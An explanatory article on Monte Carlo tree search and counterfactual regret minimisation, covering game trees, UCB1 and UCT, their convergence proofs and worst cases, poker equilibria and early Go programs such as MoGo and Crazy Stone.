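# Monte Carlo tree search and counterfactual regret minimisation in game-playing AI

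## Games, strategies and why Go and poker were hard

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) are algorithms for playing strategy games. MCTS chooses a move by sampling ways the game could continue from the current position. CFR computes a strategy for games with hidden information, such as poker, through many rounds of simulated play against itself. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which used MCTS, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported this as the first win by a computer over a professional in the full game without a handicap. The poker programs that beat professionals used CFR. One of them, Libratus, defeated top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information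 Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) calls this form of poker the primary benchmark for games with hidden information.

MCTS came out of work on search and gambling problems, and CFR came out of game theory. Neither algorithm is based on the brain, and people often cite the pair as proof that AI can advance without copying biology. However, MCTS became famous inside a system that relied on artificial neural networks, which take their name and part of their design from nerve cells. How much the algorithms achieved alone, and how much the networks added, depends on what each part does. It also helps to know why the older method that both algorithms replaced had failed.

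### Game trees and the method that won at chess

A game tree is a diagram of every possible sequence of moves in a game. The starting position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each finished game is a leaf. In noughts and crosses the root has nine branches, each of those leads to eight more branches, and the tree ends in 255,168 leaves. A computer can store the whole tree and work out perfect play by starting at the leaves and moving back towards the root. It scores each finished game +1 if crosses wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if noughts wins. A position where crosses is to move then takes the highest value among the positions directly below it, and a position where noughts is to move takes the lowest. This value is the position's minimax value, the result under perfect play by both sides. The empty board has a minimax value of 0, which is a draw.

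*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example tree in which Black has two possible first moves and White has two replies to each. White's replies to the first move lead to positions worth +7 and −2 to Black, and the replies to the second lead to +9 and −4. White will choose the lower number each time, so Black's moves are worth −2 and −4, and Black should play the first. The +9 does not affect Black's choice, because White will never choose the reply that leads to it.

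Chess has far too many continuations to search them all. Silver and colleagues estimate about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game, which gives 35^80, or roughly 10^123, sequences. Chess programs therefore searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions they reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates a position's value without looking further ahead. The simplest version adds up the values of the pieces. Nielsen, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, recalls the beginner's scale, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined more than 8,000 factors. One of them lowered the value of a rook stuck behind its own pawn, but by less if the pawn could move aside by capturing.

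The other ingredient was alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the decision and so always returns the same move as the full search. In the small tree, once the program has found that Black's first move is worth −2, it turns to the second. If it looks first at the reply worth −4, it can stop there, because White can hold Black below −2 whatever the other reply is worth. If it looks first at the +9 reply, it has to examine both, which is why good programs first try the moves most likely to be strong. A search four moves deep with 35 choices at each turn has about 1.5 million end positions, and alpha-beta with ideal ordering examines only about 2,450 of them.

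Programs that combined deep alpha-beta search with an evaluation function built for the particular game beat the best humans at checkers, Othello and chess. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, describes this as the same formula in each case. The evaluation function was not always written by hand, as the Othello program Logistello learned its evaluation from examples.

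### Why the method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Silver and colleagues estimate about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which gives around 10^360 possible sequences. Searching four moves ahead leads to 1.5 million end positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Even ideal pruning leaves about 125,000 of the Go positions.

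Go also has an enormous number of positions. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted the legal ones exactly. A position is legal if every connected group of same-coloured stones touches at least one empty point. On a 2 × 2 board, 57 of the 81 possible arrangements are legal. The full board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, a count completed in January 2016.

The size of Go explains at most half of why computers struggled with it for so long, although it is the usual explanation. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) compares rough estimates of the size of several games with the strength of the programs of the time. It measures the game tree as the smallest tree that would be enough to solve the game.

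| Game | Positions | Game tree | Programs against people, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^17 | 10^32 | stronger than the best human |
| Othello | 10^30 | 10^58 | stronger than the best human |
| Go, 9×9 board | 10^40 | 10^85 | far weaker |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | at least level with the best human |
| Go-moku (five in a row), 15×15 | 10^100 | 10^80 | solved |
| Go, 19×19 board | 10^160 | 10^400 | far weaker |

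9×9 Go is a smaller game than chess by both measures, yet programs played it badly. Bouzy and Cazenave blamed the evaluation function and rejected the explanation that few people had worked on the small board. Small-board programs improved quickly after 2006, when MCTS gave them a different way to evaluate positions, which supports Bouzy and Cazenave's view.

Go positions are hard to score partly because all stones are alike, so there is no high-value piece to count like the queen in chess. Gelly and colleagues point out that a stone placed early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later, and that a lead in territory often goes with a weaker strategic position elsewhere. They rate the best hand-written evaluations at beginner level. Drawing on experience with his own program, Explorer, Müller (2002) reports in *Counting the Score* that full-board evaluation was so slow that early programs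 could not look ahead at all. It was also unreliable. Many good moves make "good shape" or defend against a threat that has not yet appeared, and these barely change the territory count or even lower it, so a program that counts territory plays greedily and overextends. A programmer also cannot simply score each region and add up the results. Müller shows a board with two corners that each belong safely to White when considered separately, but a single black move threatens both and White can answer only one of the threats.

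From 2006, Go programs using MCTS judged positions by the results of simulated games, so they no longer needed a hand-written formula. AlphaGo later added neural networks to this method.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It is made of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed rule (for example, replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The input might be a Go position written as numbers, and the output a probability for each legal move. To train the network, a computer feeds in a position from an expert's game and compares the output with the expert's move. It then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would have made that move slightly more probable, and shifts the weight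 a tiny amount that way. It repeats this for millions of positions. Nielsen stresses that nobody really understands why the result plays well, since it comes from billions of small automatic adjustments. Automatic adjustment was a practical advantage for Go, because strong players could recognise a good position but could not write down what made it good.

### Hidden information, strategies and equilibrium

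Chess, Go and noughts and crosses are games of perfect information because both players see the whole state of the game. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of imperfect information. If one player writes down a choice and hides it, the second player is at one of three places in the game tree and cannot tell which. Those three places form an information set, which is the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. In noughts and crosses, every information set contains a single position. In Texas hold'em, a player who has just received two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, one for each pair from the remaining 50 cards, and must use the same strategy against all of them.

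A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action at every information set. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a strategy, and so is "play each option a third of the time". If both players use the second one, neither can gain by switching alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. In the 1920s John von Neumann proved that one always exists in two-player zero-sum games, where one side wins what the other loses, and John Nash later extended the idea to more players and other payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does, provided the players alternate seats when one seat has an advantage.

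Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is how much more the strategy loses than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. Always playing rock loses one point per round to paper, so its exploitability is 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each lowers this to 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

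A strategy with low exploitability does not necessarily win the most. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the habit would win every round. Billings counts this as a serious practical limit of equilibrium play, which is fixed in advance and does not adapt to an opponent's mistakes.

### Why poker needed a different method

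In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages. Players bet after the private cards are dealt and again after each stage, and a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. The limit version fixes the size of bets. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 3.2 × 10^14 information sets in the limit game. The no-limit version lets players bet any whole number of chips up to all they have, and the form that researchers used in their annual competition from 2010 has 6.4 × 10^161 information sets. Go has about 300 million times as many legal positions, but both games are far too large for any computer to list them all.

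Here too the raw count is less informative than it seems. The competition's previous no-limit game had the same stacks relative to the blinds (the forced opening bets) but coarser units of money, and it had only 1.4 × 10^48 information sets. Allowing finer bets added more than a hundred orders of magnitude, yet as Johanson remarks, a player with 20,000 dollars gains little by distinguishing a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar one.

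The deeper problem is that the chess method fails in games with hidden information, whatever their size. Brown and colleagues show this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors pays two points instead of one. The equilibrium strategy is to play rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20% of the time. Against an opponent who does so, all three choices have an expected value of zero. A program that looks one move ahead and uses those equilibrium values, as a chess program would, gets three zeros and cannot work out the 40/40/20 mix from them. "Always rock" looks as good as any other strategy, though it loses a point a round to an opponent who adapts. In chess or Go, a player needs only the correct values of the next positions to choose well. With hidden information those values are not enough, because they assume that the opponent's play stays the same when the player's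 own play changes.

Bluffing arises for the same reason. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips before the last bet, and Ann has either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal chance. Bob's hand lies in between. Ann may bet 100 or check, which means staying in without betting. If she bets only her winners, Bob always folds and she never wins more than the pot. If she bets every hand, Bob always calls and profits from her losers. Her best plan is to bet every winner and half the losers, so that one bet in three is a bluff. Bob then risks 100 to win 200 with a one-in-three chance of winning, so calling gains him nothing on average. His best plan is to call half the time, which makes her bluffs worthless on average. Both have to choose at random, since a bluff that Bob can predict is useless. The value of Bob's call depends on how Ann plays hands she may not be holding, so it can't be worked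 out from the actual cards alone.

In real poker, each player's inferences depend on the other's. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack* that the right decision depends on what the opponent probably holds. The opponent's past bets are evidence of that, but what they reveal depends on what the opponent has inferred about one's own hand. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) states the general point that the value of a situation depends on players' beliefs and on their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Alpha-beta needs to finish evaluating one branch of the tree before moving on to the next, but in poker the branches are not independent.

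In poker, the opponent's hidden cards matter to almost every decision. Backgammon has dice but no hidden information, and programs handle the dice by averaging over the rolls. Scrabble hides the opponent's letters, but they matter so little to strategy that programs surpassed the best humans without modelling the opponent.

Until DeepStack, a 2017 poker program, nobody knew a theoretically sound way to do chess-style lookahead with hidden information, so competitive programs typically computed a strategy for the whole game before the first hand, often with CFR. Storing such a strategy for limit hold'em takes 33 terabytes at one byte per action, even if hands that differ only in their suits count as one. A complete strategy for no-limit hold'em was too large for any computer to store, so researchers solved a smaller game with about 10^14 situations and translated its strategy back to the full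 game.

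## How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

A program with no formula for scoring a Go position can still estimate the position's value using only the rules of the game. It picks random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won. This simulated game is called a playout, or rollout. One playout gives very little information, so the program uses the share of wins over many playouts as its estimate. MCTS concentrates playouts on the positions where they matter most.

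### Flat sampling and its flaw

The simplest method, flat sampling, gives every legal move the same number of playouts and then plays the move that won most often. Delattre and Fournier (2017), in *On Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Games with Alternate Moves*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Bruce Abramson. The random error in these estimates shrinks with more playouts. If a move wins about half of its random games, the estimate is typically off by five percentage points after 100 playouts and by half a percentage point after 10,000.

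Running more playouts does not remove the error of assuming a random opponent. Suppose Black can choose between two moves, X and Y. White has ten replies to X. Nine are blunders, after which Black wins 90% of random games, and after the tenth Black always loses. A random White plays the tenth reply one time in ten, so X scores 81%. After Y, Black wins 60% of random games whatever White does. Flat sampling therefore selects X, and a million playouts would only make the 81% estimate more precise. A competent White plays the tenth reply and wins. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *UCT* describes this as the weakness that UCT, the standard form of MCTS, corrects.

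Flat sampling also wastes effort, because a bad move gets as many playouts as a good one. If a program could ignore half the moves at every turn, the work of looking ten moves ahead would fall about a thousandfold. But it is hard to tell which moves to ignore when there is little evidence about any of them.

### The bandit problem and UCB1

Statisticians had already studied this difficulty as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each of which pays out at random around a fixed average that the gambler does not know. Always playing the machine with the best record risks missing a better one that started with bad luck, but trying the others costs money if they are worse.

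Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, judged strategies by their regret, which here means the expected loss from not playing the best machine every time. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. A gambler who picks a random machine on, say, one play in ten does much worse, because the random plays never stop and regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

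Auer and colleagues proposed a rule called UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). The gambler plays each machine once and from then on always plays the machine with the highest score:

```
score = average payoff + c × √(ln N / n)
```

N is the total number of plays so far, n is the number of plays of this machine, and ln is the natural logarithm. For payoffs between 0 and 1, UCB1 sets c to √2, or about 1.41. The second term is a bonus for lack of evidence. It shrinks each time the gambler plays this machine and grows slowly while the gambler plays the others, so the gambler never permanently abandons any machine.

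Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 keeps regret logarithmic after any number of plays, and the proof explains the form of the bonus. After t plays in all, the chance that a machine's observed average is above its true value by more than the bonus is at most 1/t⁴, and so is the chance that it is below by more than the bonus. The gambler can pick a worse machine only if the best machine's average is too low by more than its bonus, the worse machine's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the worse machine has had so few plays that its bonus still exceeds half the gap between their true values. The first two cases are so rare that they account for about three plays of the worse machine on average, however long the gambler continues. The third ends once the worse machine has had 8 × ln N / gap² plays, where N is the total number of plays. With two machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average,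 the gambler plays the worse one at most about 1,030 times in 100,000 on average. With averages of 0.55 and 0.45, the limit rises to about 9,200 because the machines are harder to tell apart.

Auer and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 plays. A rule that explored at random at a slowly falling rate usually did best when they tuned it to the particular set of machines, but its results deteriorated quickly without that tuning. A variant of UCB1 that also measured how much each machine's payoffs varied came close to the tuned rule in most cases, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

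### The four steps

Two 2006 papers turned these ideas into a search method. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined playouts with a tree that grows one simulation at a time, and chose each move with a probability that reflected its chance of being better than the current best. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem, with the moves as machines and the playout results as rewards. They called their algorithm UCT, short for UCB applied to trees.

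Each node of the tree represents a position and stores its number of visits, N, and its number of wins, W. The search starts with only the current position and repeats four steps until time runs out.

```
function choose_move(current position):
    create a root node for the current position, with N = 0, W = 0

    repeat until time runs out:
        node = root
        path = [root]

        # 1. Selection: walk down through the stored tree
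        while the game is not over at node
              and every legal move from node already has a child node:
            node = the child with the highest
                   W(child)/N(child) + c × √(ln N(node) / N(child))
            add node to path

        # 2. Expansion: add one new position
        if the game is not over at node:
            node = a new child for an untried move, with N = 0, W = 0
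            add node to path

        # 3. Playout: finish the game at random
        play random legal moves from node until the game ends

        # 4. Backing up: record the result along the path
        for each v in path:
            N(v) = N(v) + 1
            if the player who moved into v won:
                W(v) = W(v) + 1

    return the move from the root whose child has the largest N
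```

The last line of the fourth step makes the search work for two players. Each node records wins for the player whose move led there, so when White is to move, the selection step looks for White's best reply. A draw can count as half a win for each side.

In their survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) stress that the basic version needs no knowledge of the game beyond its rules and that a program can stop it at any moment and get a usable answer. MCTS has a rough ranking of all the moves once it has tried each one once, and every further playout refines it, whereas an unfinished alpha-beta search at a fixed depth may not yet have looked at the best move. The tree also grows deeper below promising moves than below poor ones. To save memory, Coulom's Go program, Crazy Stone, added a new node only when a simulated game passed through a position for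 at least the second time.

Programs differ in how they make the final choice. Kocsis and Szepesvári return the move with the highest average, and Delattre and Fournier describe choosing the most-visited move as an alternative. Visit count is more cautious. A move with 3 wins in 4 playouts has a better average than one with 600 in 1,000, but four playouts are weak evidence. Coulom gave the same reason for a related rule inside the tree, where he preferred the value of the most-searched move to that of the best-scoring one.

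### One selection worked through

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and there are three possible moves. Move A has won 36 of 60 playouts, B has won 15 of 30, and C has won 4 of 10. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

| Move | Average | √(ln 100 / n) | Score with c = 1.41 | Score with c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
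| C | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.60 |

With c = 1.41 the next playout goes to C, the move with the worst record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C then loses five playouts in a row, its score falls just below B's and the next playout goes to B. With c = 0.3 the bonus has little effect, and the next playout goes to A. If the program had to move now, it would play A with either value of c, since A has the most visits.

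The constant c therefore controls how widely the search looks, and programmers usually choose it by experiment. Delattre and Fournier report an earlier finding that c = 0 is often best in games without chance, provided the program adds small constants to the win and visit counts so that early results do not dominate. They find this unsurprising because the bonus guards against runs of bad luck, which disappear in a game without dice once the search reaches finished games. However, setting c to zero removes the guarantee that the search will eventually return to every move.

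### Why an average can stand in for minimax

MCTS values a position by averaging all the playouts that passed through it, including those through weak moves, whereas minimax uses the value of the best move. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, lists this as one of the basic differences between MCTS and alpha-beta. The average approaches the minimax value because the search sends a growing share of the playouts to the best move.

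In the example above, the position has 55 wins in 100 playouts, an average of 0.55, even though its best move scores 0.60. Suppose that 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 are the true values of the three moves and the search continues with c = 1.41. After 10,000 visits to the position, A has had about 8,830 and the position's average is 0.585. After 100,000, A has had about 97,800 and the average is 0.597. The weaker moves still get visits, but too few to lower the average much.

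The same mechanism removes the flaw in flat sampling. Once Black's move X is in the tree, White's ten replies become their own bandit problem, scored from White's side. After 100 playouts through X, slightly more than half have gone to the reply that wins for White, and Black's average for X has dropped from 0.81 to about 0.43, already below the 0.60 for Y. After 1,000 playouts, X's average would be about 0.11.

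Coulom measured how well averages and maximums work at different stages. He took 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's self-play games and searched each with about 524,000 simulations. Each time the number of simulations doubled, he compared each method's value with a reference value computed from twice as many simulations. The errors below are in points of the final score on a small Go board. A negative bias means the method underestimated the position.

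| Simulations | Average: typical error | Average: bias | Maximum: typical error | Maximum: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.4 | −3.3 | 41.7 | +37.0 |
| 1,024 | 6.3 | −4.9 | 9.5 | +7.9 |
| 16,384 | 2.3 | −0.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 262,144 | 1.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

The maximum does badly at first because the highest of many noisy estimates usually belongs to a lucky move. The average is too low because it includes the bad moves, but it is much steadier. Coulom's reference values came from his formula, a blend of the average and the value of the most-searched move, so the comparison in the table reflects stability as well as accuracy. That blend beat both the maximum and the average at every stage in the table. UCT keeps the plain average and relies on visits concentrating on the better moves to correct it.

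Kocsis and Szepesvári tested whether the correction works on artificial games in which each move carries a hidden number and the sign of the total along the path decides the winner. They used trees with 2 moves per turn and 20 turns, and with 8 moves per turn and 8 turns, generating 200 random trees of each shape and doing 200 runs on each tree. Flat sampling's error rate levelled off at a substantial value, while UCT's fell towards zero. UCT needed about as many playouts to get there as alpha-beta needed end positions, and this number grew roughly with the square root of the size of the tree, as it does for alpha-beta with good move ordering. The result is encouraging, but the trees were small and random, and the experiments used a depth-adjusted bonus instead of the plain UCB1 term.

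### What the proofs cover

In a finite game with no chance and no hidden information, UCT's choice converges to a minimax move if the search runs forever. Because ln N keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected move eventually becomes large enough for the search to try it again, so it visits every position infinitely often. One move before the end of the game, each move leads to a fixed result, so its average is exact, and the share of visits that go to worse moves shrinks towards zero. The position's average therefore tends to its minimax value. The same reasoning then applies one move earlier, and so on back to the root.

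Kocsis and Szepesvári aimed for a stronger result that also covered how fast this happens. They worked with decision processes, in which one player acts in an environment that may be random. They stated that the error in the root's average falls in proportion to ln n / n, where n is the number of playouts, and that the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as a power of n.

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the 2006 proof is incomplete. UCB1's guarantee assumes that each machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average. Inside a tree, a move's payoffs come from another bandit problem one level down, where the algorithm is still learning, so they drift and depend on one another. The proof relies on a lemma that requires a form of independence these payoffs lack. It also requires large deviations of each node's regret from its average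 to be exponentially rare. Other researchers had already shown that UCB does not achieve this even for ordinary slot machines, where the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size.

Shah and colleagues repaired the result by replacing the bonus √(ln N / n) with a larger one proportional to N^(1/4) / √n. At 100 visits the numerators are about 2.1 for the old bonus and 3.2 for the new one, and at a million visits they are 3.7 and 31.6. With this polynomial bonus they proved that the error from limited sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, for a single decision-maker that values rewards less the later they arrive. The PUCT rule in AlphaGo's successors also has a polynomial bonus, although its designers did not take it from this proof.

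Later analyses have mostly taken the same approach. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the argument to environments where chance affects the next state, and *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) builds on the same kind of polynomial bound for a search that merges repeated positions. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) says that Kocsis and Szepesvári "argued for" convergence, and cites the papers on polynomial bonuses for results on finite numbers of playouts.

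### The worst case

UCT's long-run guarantee doesn't specify how long the search must run. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a small game in which UCT would take longer to find the best plan than any computer could run. The game has one player and, in one version, 20 steps. At each step the player can stop or go on. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Going on every time gives a reward of 1, so the best plan is never to stop.

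When the search goes on at the first step, it usually stops a little later and receives less than 0.95, so the average payoff for going on falls below the payoff for stopping. After that, the search tries going on again only because of the bonus. The same misleading pattern repeats at every later step, and the search must go on at every step in a single playout to find the payoff of 1.

With D steps, the bonus at each step has to cover a gap of at least 1/D. Coquelin and Munos derived from this that to reach one step n times, the search must reach the step before it at least e^(n / 2D²) times, so each step adds another exponential on top of the last. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and showed that the conclusion still holds. For a game of 16 steps, UCT needs at least e^(e^25) playouts, a number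 with about 31 billion digits. A full binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 end positions, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

The larger bonus helps, but the worst case remains impractical. With the fourth-root form that Shah and colleagues later used, the number of visits roughly squares from one step to the next, instead of growing exponentially at each step. Orseau and Munos calculate that a game of 25 steps still takes more than 10^100 playouts, against about 34 million for an exhaustive search. They derive a similar bound for AlphaGo's rule when its prior probabilities favour neither move. An algorithm can be proven to converge and still be impractically slow in the worst case, because the effect of depth is hidden in the proof's constants.

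Coquelin and Munos designed their game to defeat UCT, so it does not show how the algorithm behaves in Go. Orseau and Munos also note that a program could avoid the bound by never visiting a finished game twice. But real games contain the same pattern in any long winning line where every departure is bad. Coulom reported that most of Crazy Stone's losses to the program GNU Go came from tactics too deep for its search to find, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board with forced moves.

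Making the search safe against such cases takes a lot of computation. Coquelin and Munos proposed a version with a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, and proved a much better worst-case bound for it. However, this version loses the selectivity that makes MCTS useful, because it samples two moves almost equally for a very long time, even when every line after one gives a reward of 0 and every line after the other gives 1.

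UCB1 may also be the wrong rule because a gambler loses money on every bad play, while a program loses nothing by simulating a bad move, as long as it finally plays a good one. Coulom raised this objection in 2006, and Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a program that only has to pick its next move. Coulom thought the objection applied mainly at the root. Deeper in the tree, the aim is to estimate a position's value, so it makes sense to concentrate on the best move.

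### Why plain MCTS does not find equilibria in poker

A playout must start from a definite position, but a poker player cannot see all the cards. A common remedy is determinization, in which the program deals the hidden cards at random, consistently with what it has seen, searches the resulting game as though every card were face up, and averages the results over many deals.

Determinization fails in the bluffing example from the previous section. Suppose Ann holds the hand that is certain to lose and uses determinization to decide whether to bluff for the pot of 100 chips. Both players' cards are visible in every simulated deal, so the simulated Bob knows she is bluffing and calls, and she loses 100 chips each time. The search therefore recommends that Ann never bluff. If she follows that recommendation, Bob can fold whenever she bets, and she wins an average of 50 chips a hand. Her equilibrium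 strategy, which bluffs with half of the losing hands, wins an average of 75.

Another remedy, information set MCTS, keeps one node for all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, so the simulated Bob must choose one policy against all of Ann's possible hands. The selection rule is still a problem, because an equilibrium often requires a player to mix moves in exact proportions, and UCB1 cannot find those proportions.

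A variant of rock-paper-scissors in which rounds with scissors count double shows why UCB1 can fail to settle on an equilibrium. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three choices do equally well on average, so UCB1's bonus favours the choice with the fewest visits and over time spreads the visits evenly. A program that then plays each option a third of the time loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock. If it always plays the most-visited option instead, it loses one or two points per round to the right reply. Even two UCB1 players that started at the equilibrium would move away from it.

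In Go, the value of a position depends only on the play that can follow from it. As the search improves below a node, visits concentrate on the better moves and the averages there settle. With hidden information, the value of Bob's call also depends on how often Ann bets with other hands, and the search stores those frequencies elsewhere in the tree and keeps changing them. When Ann's play changes, so does Bob's best reply, which changes Ann's best play again, and this process need not settle. Kocsis and Szepesvári noted that UCB has no regret guarantee against an adversary, and that a rule that chooses at random, favouring options that have done better, is preferable there.

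*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* lists hidden information as a continuing challenge for MCTS and notes that few formal guarantees exist for the adaptations. Later work on games with simultaneous moves shows that the tree itself does not cause the difficulty. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) keeps the tree but replaces the bandit rule at each node with regret matching, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive accumulated regret. After the search, it returns the average of all the strategies it used instead of the most-visited move. Both changes also appear in CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and his co-authors introduced for poker in 2007.

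## What tree search achieved without neural networks

Choosing Go moves by playing random games is an older idea than MCTS. Brügmann (1993), in *Monte Carlo Go*, described a program called Gobble that used simulated annealing, a method from physics. The method imitates the way a slowly cooled metal settles into a regular crystal, making many random changes at first and fewer as an artificial temperature falls. For each point on the board, Gobble kept the average score of all the random games in which a player had been the first to play there, at any stage of the game. It tried the moves with the best averages first, but swapped their order at random, less often as the temperature fell. After 10,000 random games from an empty 9×9 board, the central points averaged about 5 points for Black and the corners 1 or 2, so Gobble had found that central points were better opening moves without being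 programmed to prefer them.

Brügmann rated Gobble at about 25 kyu. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A gap of one amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts. Gobble was therefore a little better than a beginner, though the only Go knowledge built into it beyond the rules was a ban on filling its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Without that ban, random games would hardly ever end.

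Thirteen years later, the new tree searches made the idea competitive. Crazy Stone won the 9×9 gold medal at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, a contest between programs, and reached the level of GnuGo, an established program built on hand-written patterns. MoGo, developed by a French team, was the first Go program to use UCT. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) puts GnuGo at about 1,800 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. By 2007 MoGo and Crazy Stone were both at about 2,500 on the 9×9 board, high enough to be expected to beat GnuGo in about 98% of games.

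### The knowledge inside the search

UCT with purely random playouts did not produce these results. MoGo chose its playout moves by four rules, in order of priority:

1. If the opponent's last move threatens to capture some stones at once, play a move that saves them.
2. Otherwise, if the eight points around that move match a small pattern for cutting or blocking stones, play there.
3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
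4. Otherwise, play at random.

The rules were crude compared with the thousands of patterns in older programs, but they only had to make the simulated games look more like Go, not find the best move.

Crazy Stone's second version learned its patterns from expert games. Coulom treated each expert move as a tournament in which the pattern at the chosen point had beaten the patterns at every other legal point. The program calculated a rating for each pattern from many such results, and in playouts it chose moves in proportion to their ratings. A larger set of 17,000 patterns determined which moves the tree search considered first. AlphaGo later used a neural network, its policy network, for this purpose.

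Better playout moves did not always make a better program. Gelly and colleagues explain that random playout errors partly cancel out, but a rule that plays well in most positions and always makes the same mistake in the rest gives the search the same wrong result there every time. The program Erica therefore used simulation balancing, which tuned 2,000 parameters so that the average playout result came close to the value from a deep search, whether or not the individual moves were strong. Erica won the full-board gold medal at the 2010 Computer Olympiad.

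The other large gain came from sharing statistics between positions. Plain MCTS evaluates each move in each position separately, so it needs many playouts before it can compare them. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) applies Gobble's shortcut inside the tree. When it evaluates a move in a position, it also counts the playouts in which the same player made that move at any later point. In an example from Gelly and Silver, playing move *a* at once lost both playouts, while move *b* won two out of three, so plain MCTS ranks *b* higher. But *a* won three of the five playouts in which Black played it later, and *b* only two of five, so RAVE ranks *a* higher.

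RAVE's estimate arrives quickly but is often wrong, because a move that saves a group now may be useless ten moves later. MoGo therefore blended the two averages:

```
value = (1 − β) × ordinary average + β × RAVE average
β = √( k / (3N + k) )
```

N is the number of visits to the position, and k is the number of visits at which both averages count equally. With k = 1,000, the RAVE average has a weight of 88% after 100 visits, 50% after 1,000 and 18% after 10,000. On a 9×9 board with 3,000 playouts per move, MoGo won 24% of its games against GnuGo without RAVE and 50–60% with it. With RAVE, the best setting for UCT's exploration bonus was zero, probably because RAVE kept collecting evidence about moves the search had not chosen.

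MoGo could also start each new position with an estimate instead of a blank record. The best estimates tested came from a program that had learned, by playing itself, a weight for every arrangement of stones in areas of up to 3×3 points. The program added up the weights without a neural network, and its estimates raised MoGo's winning rate from 60% to 69%. With more thinking time, the rate rose to 82% at 10,000 playouts per move and 92% at ten minutes per game.

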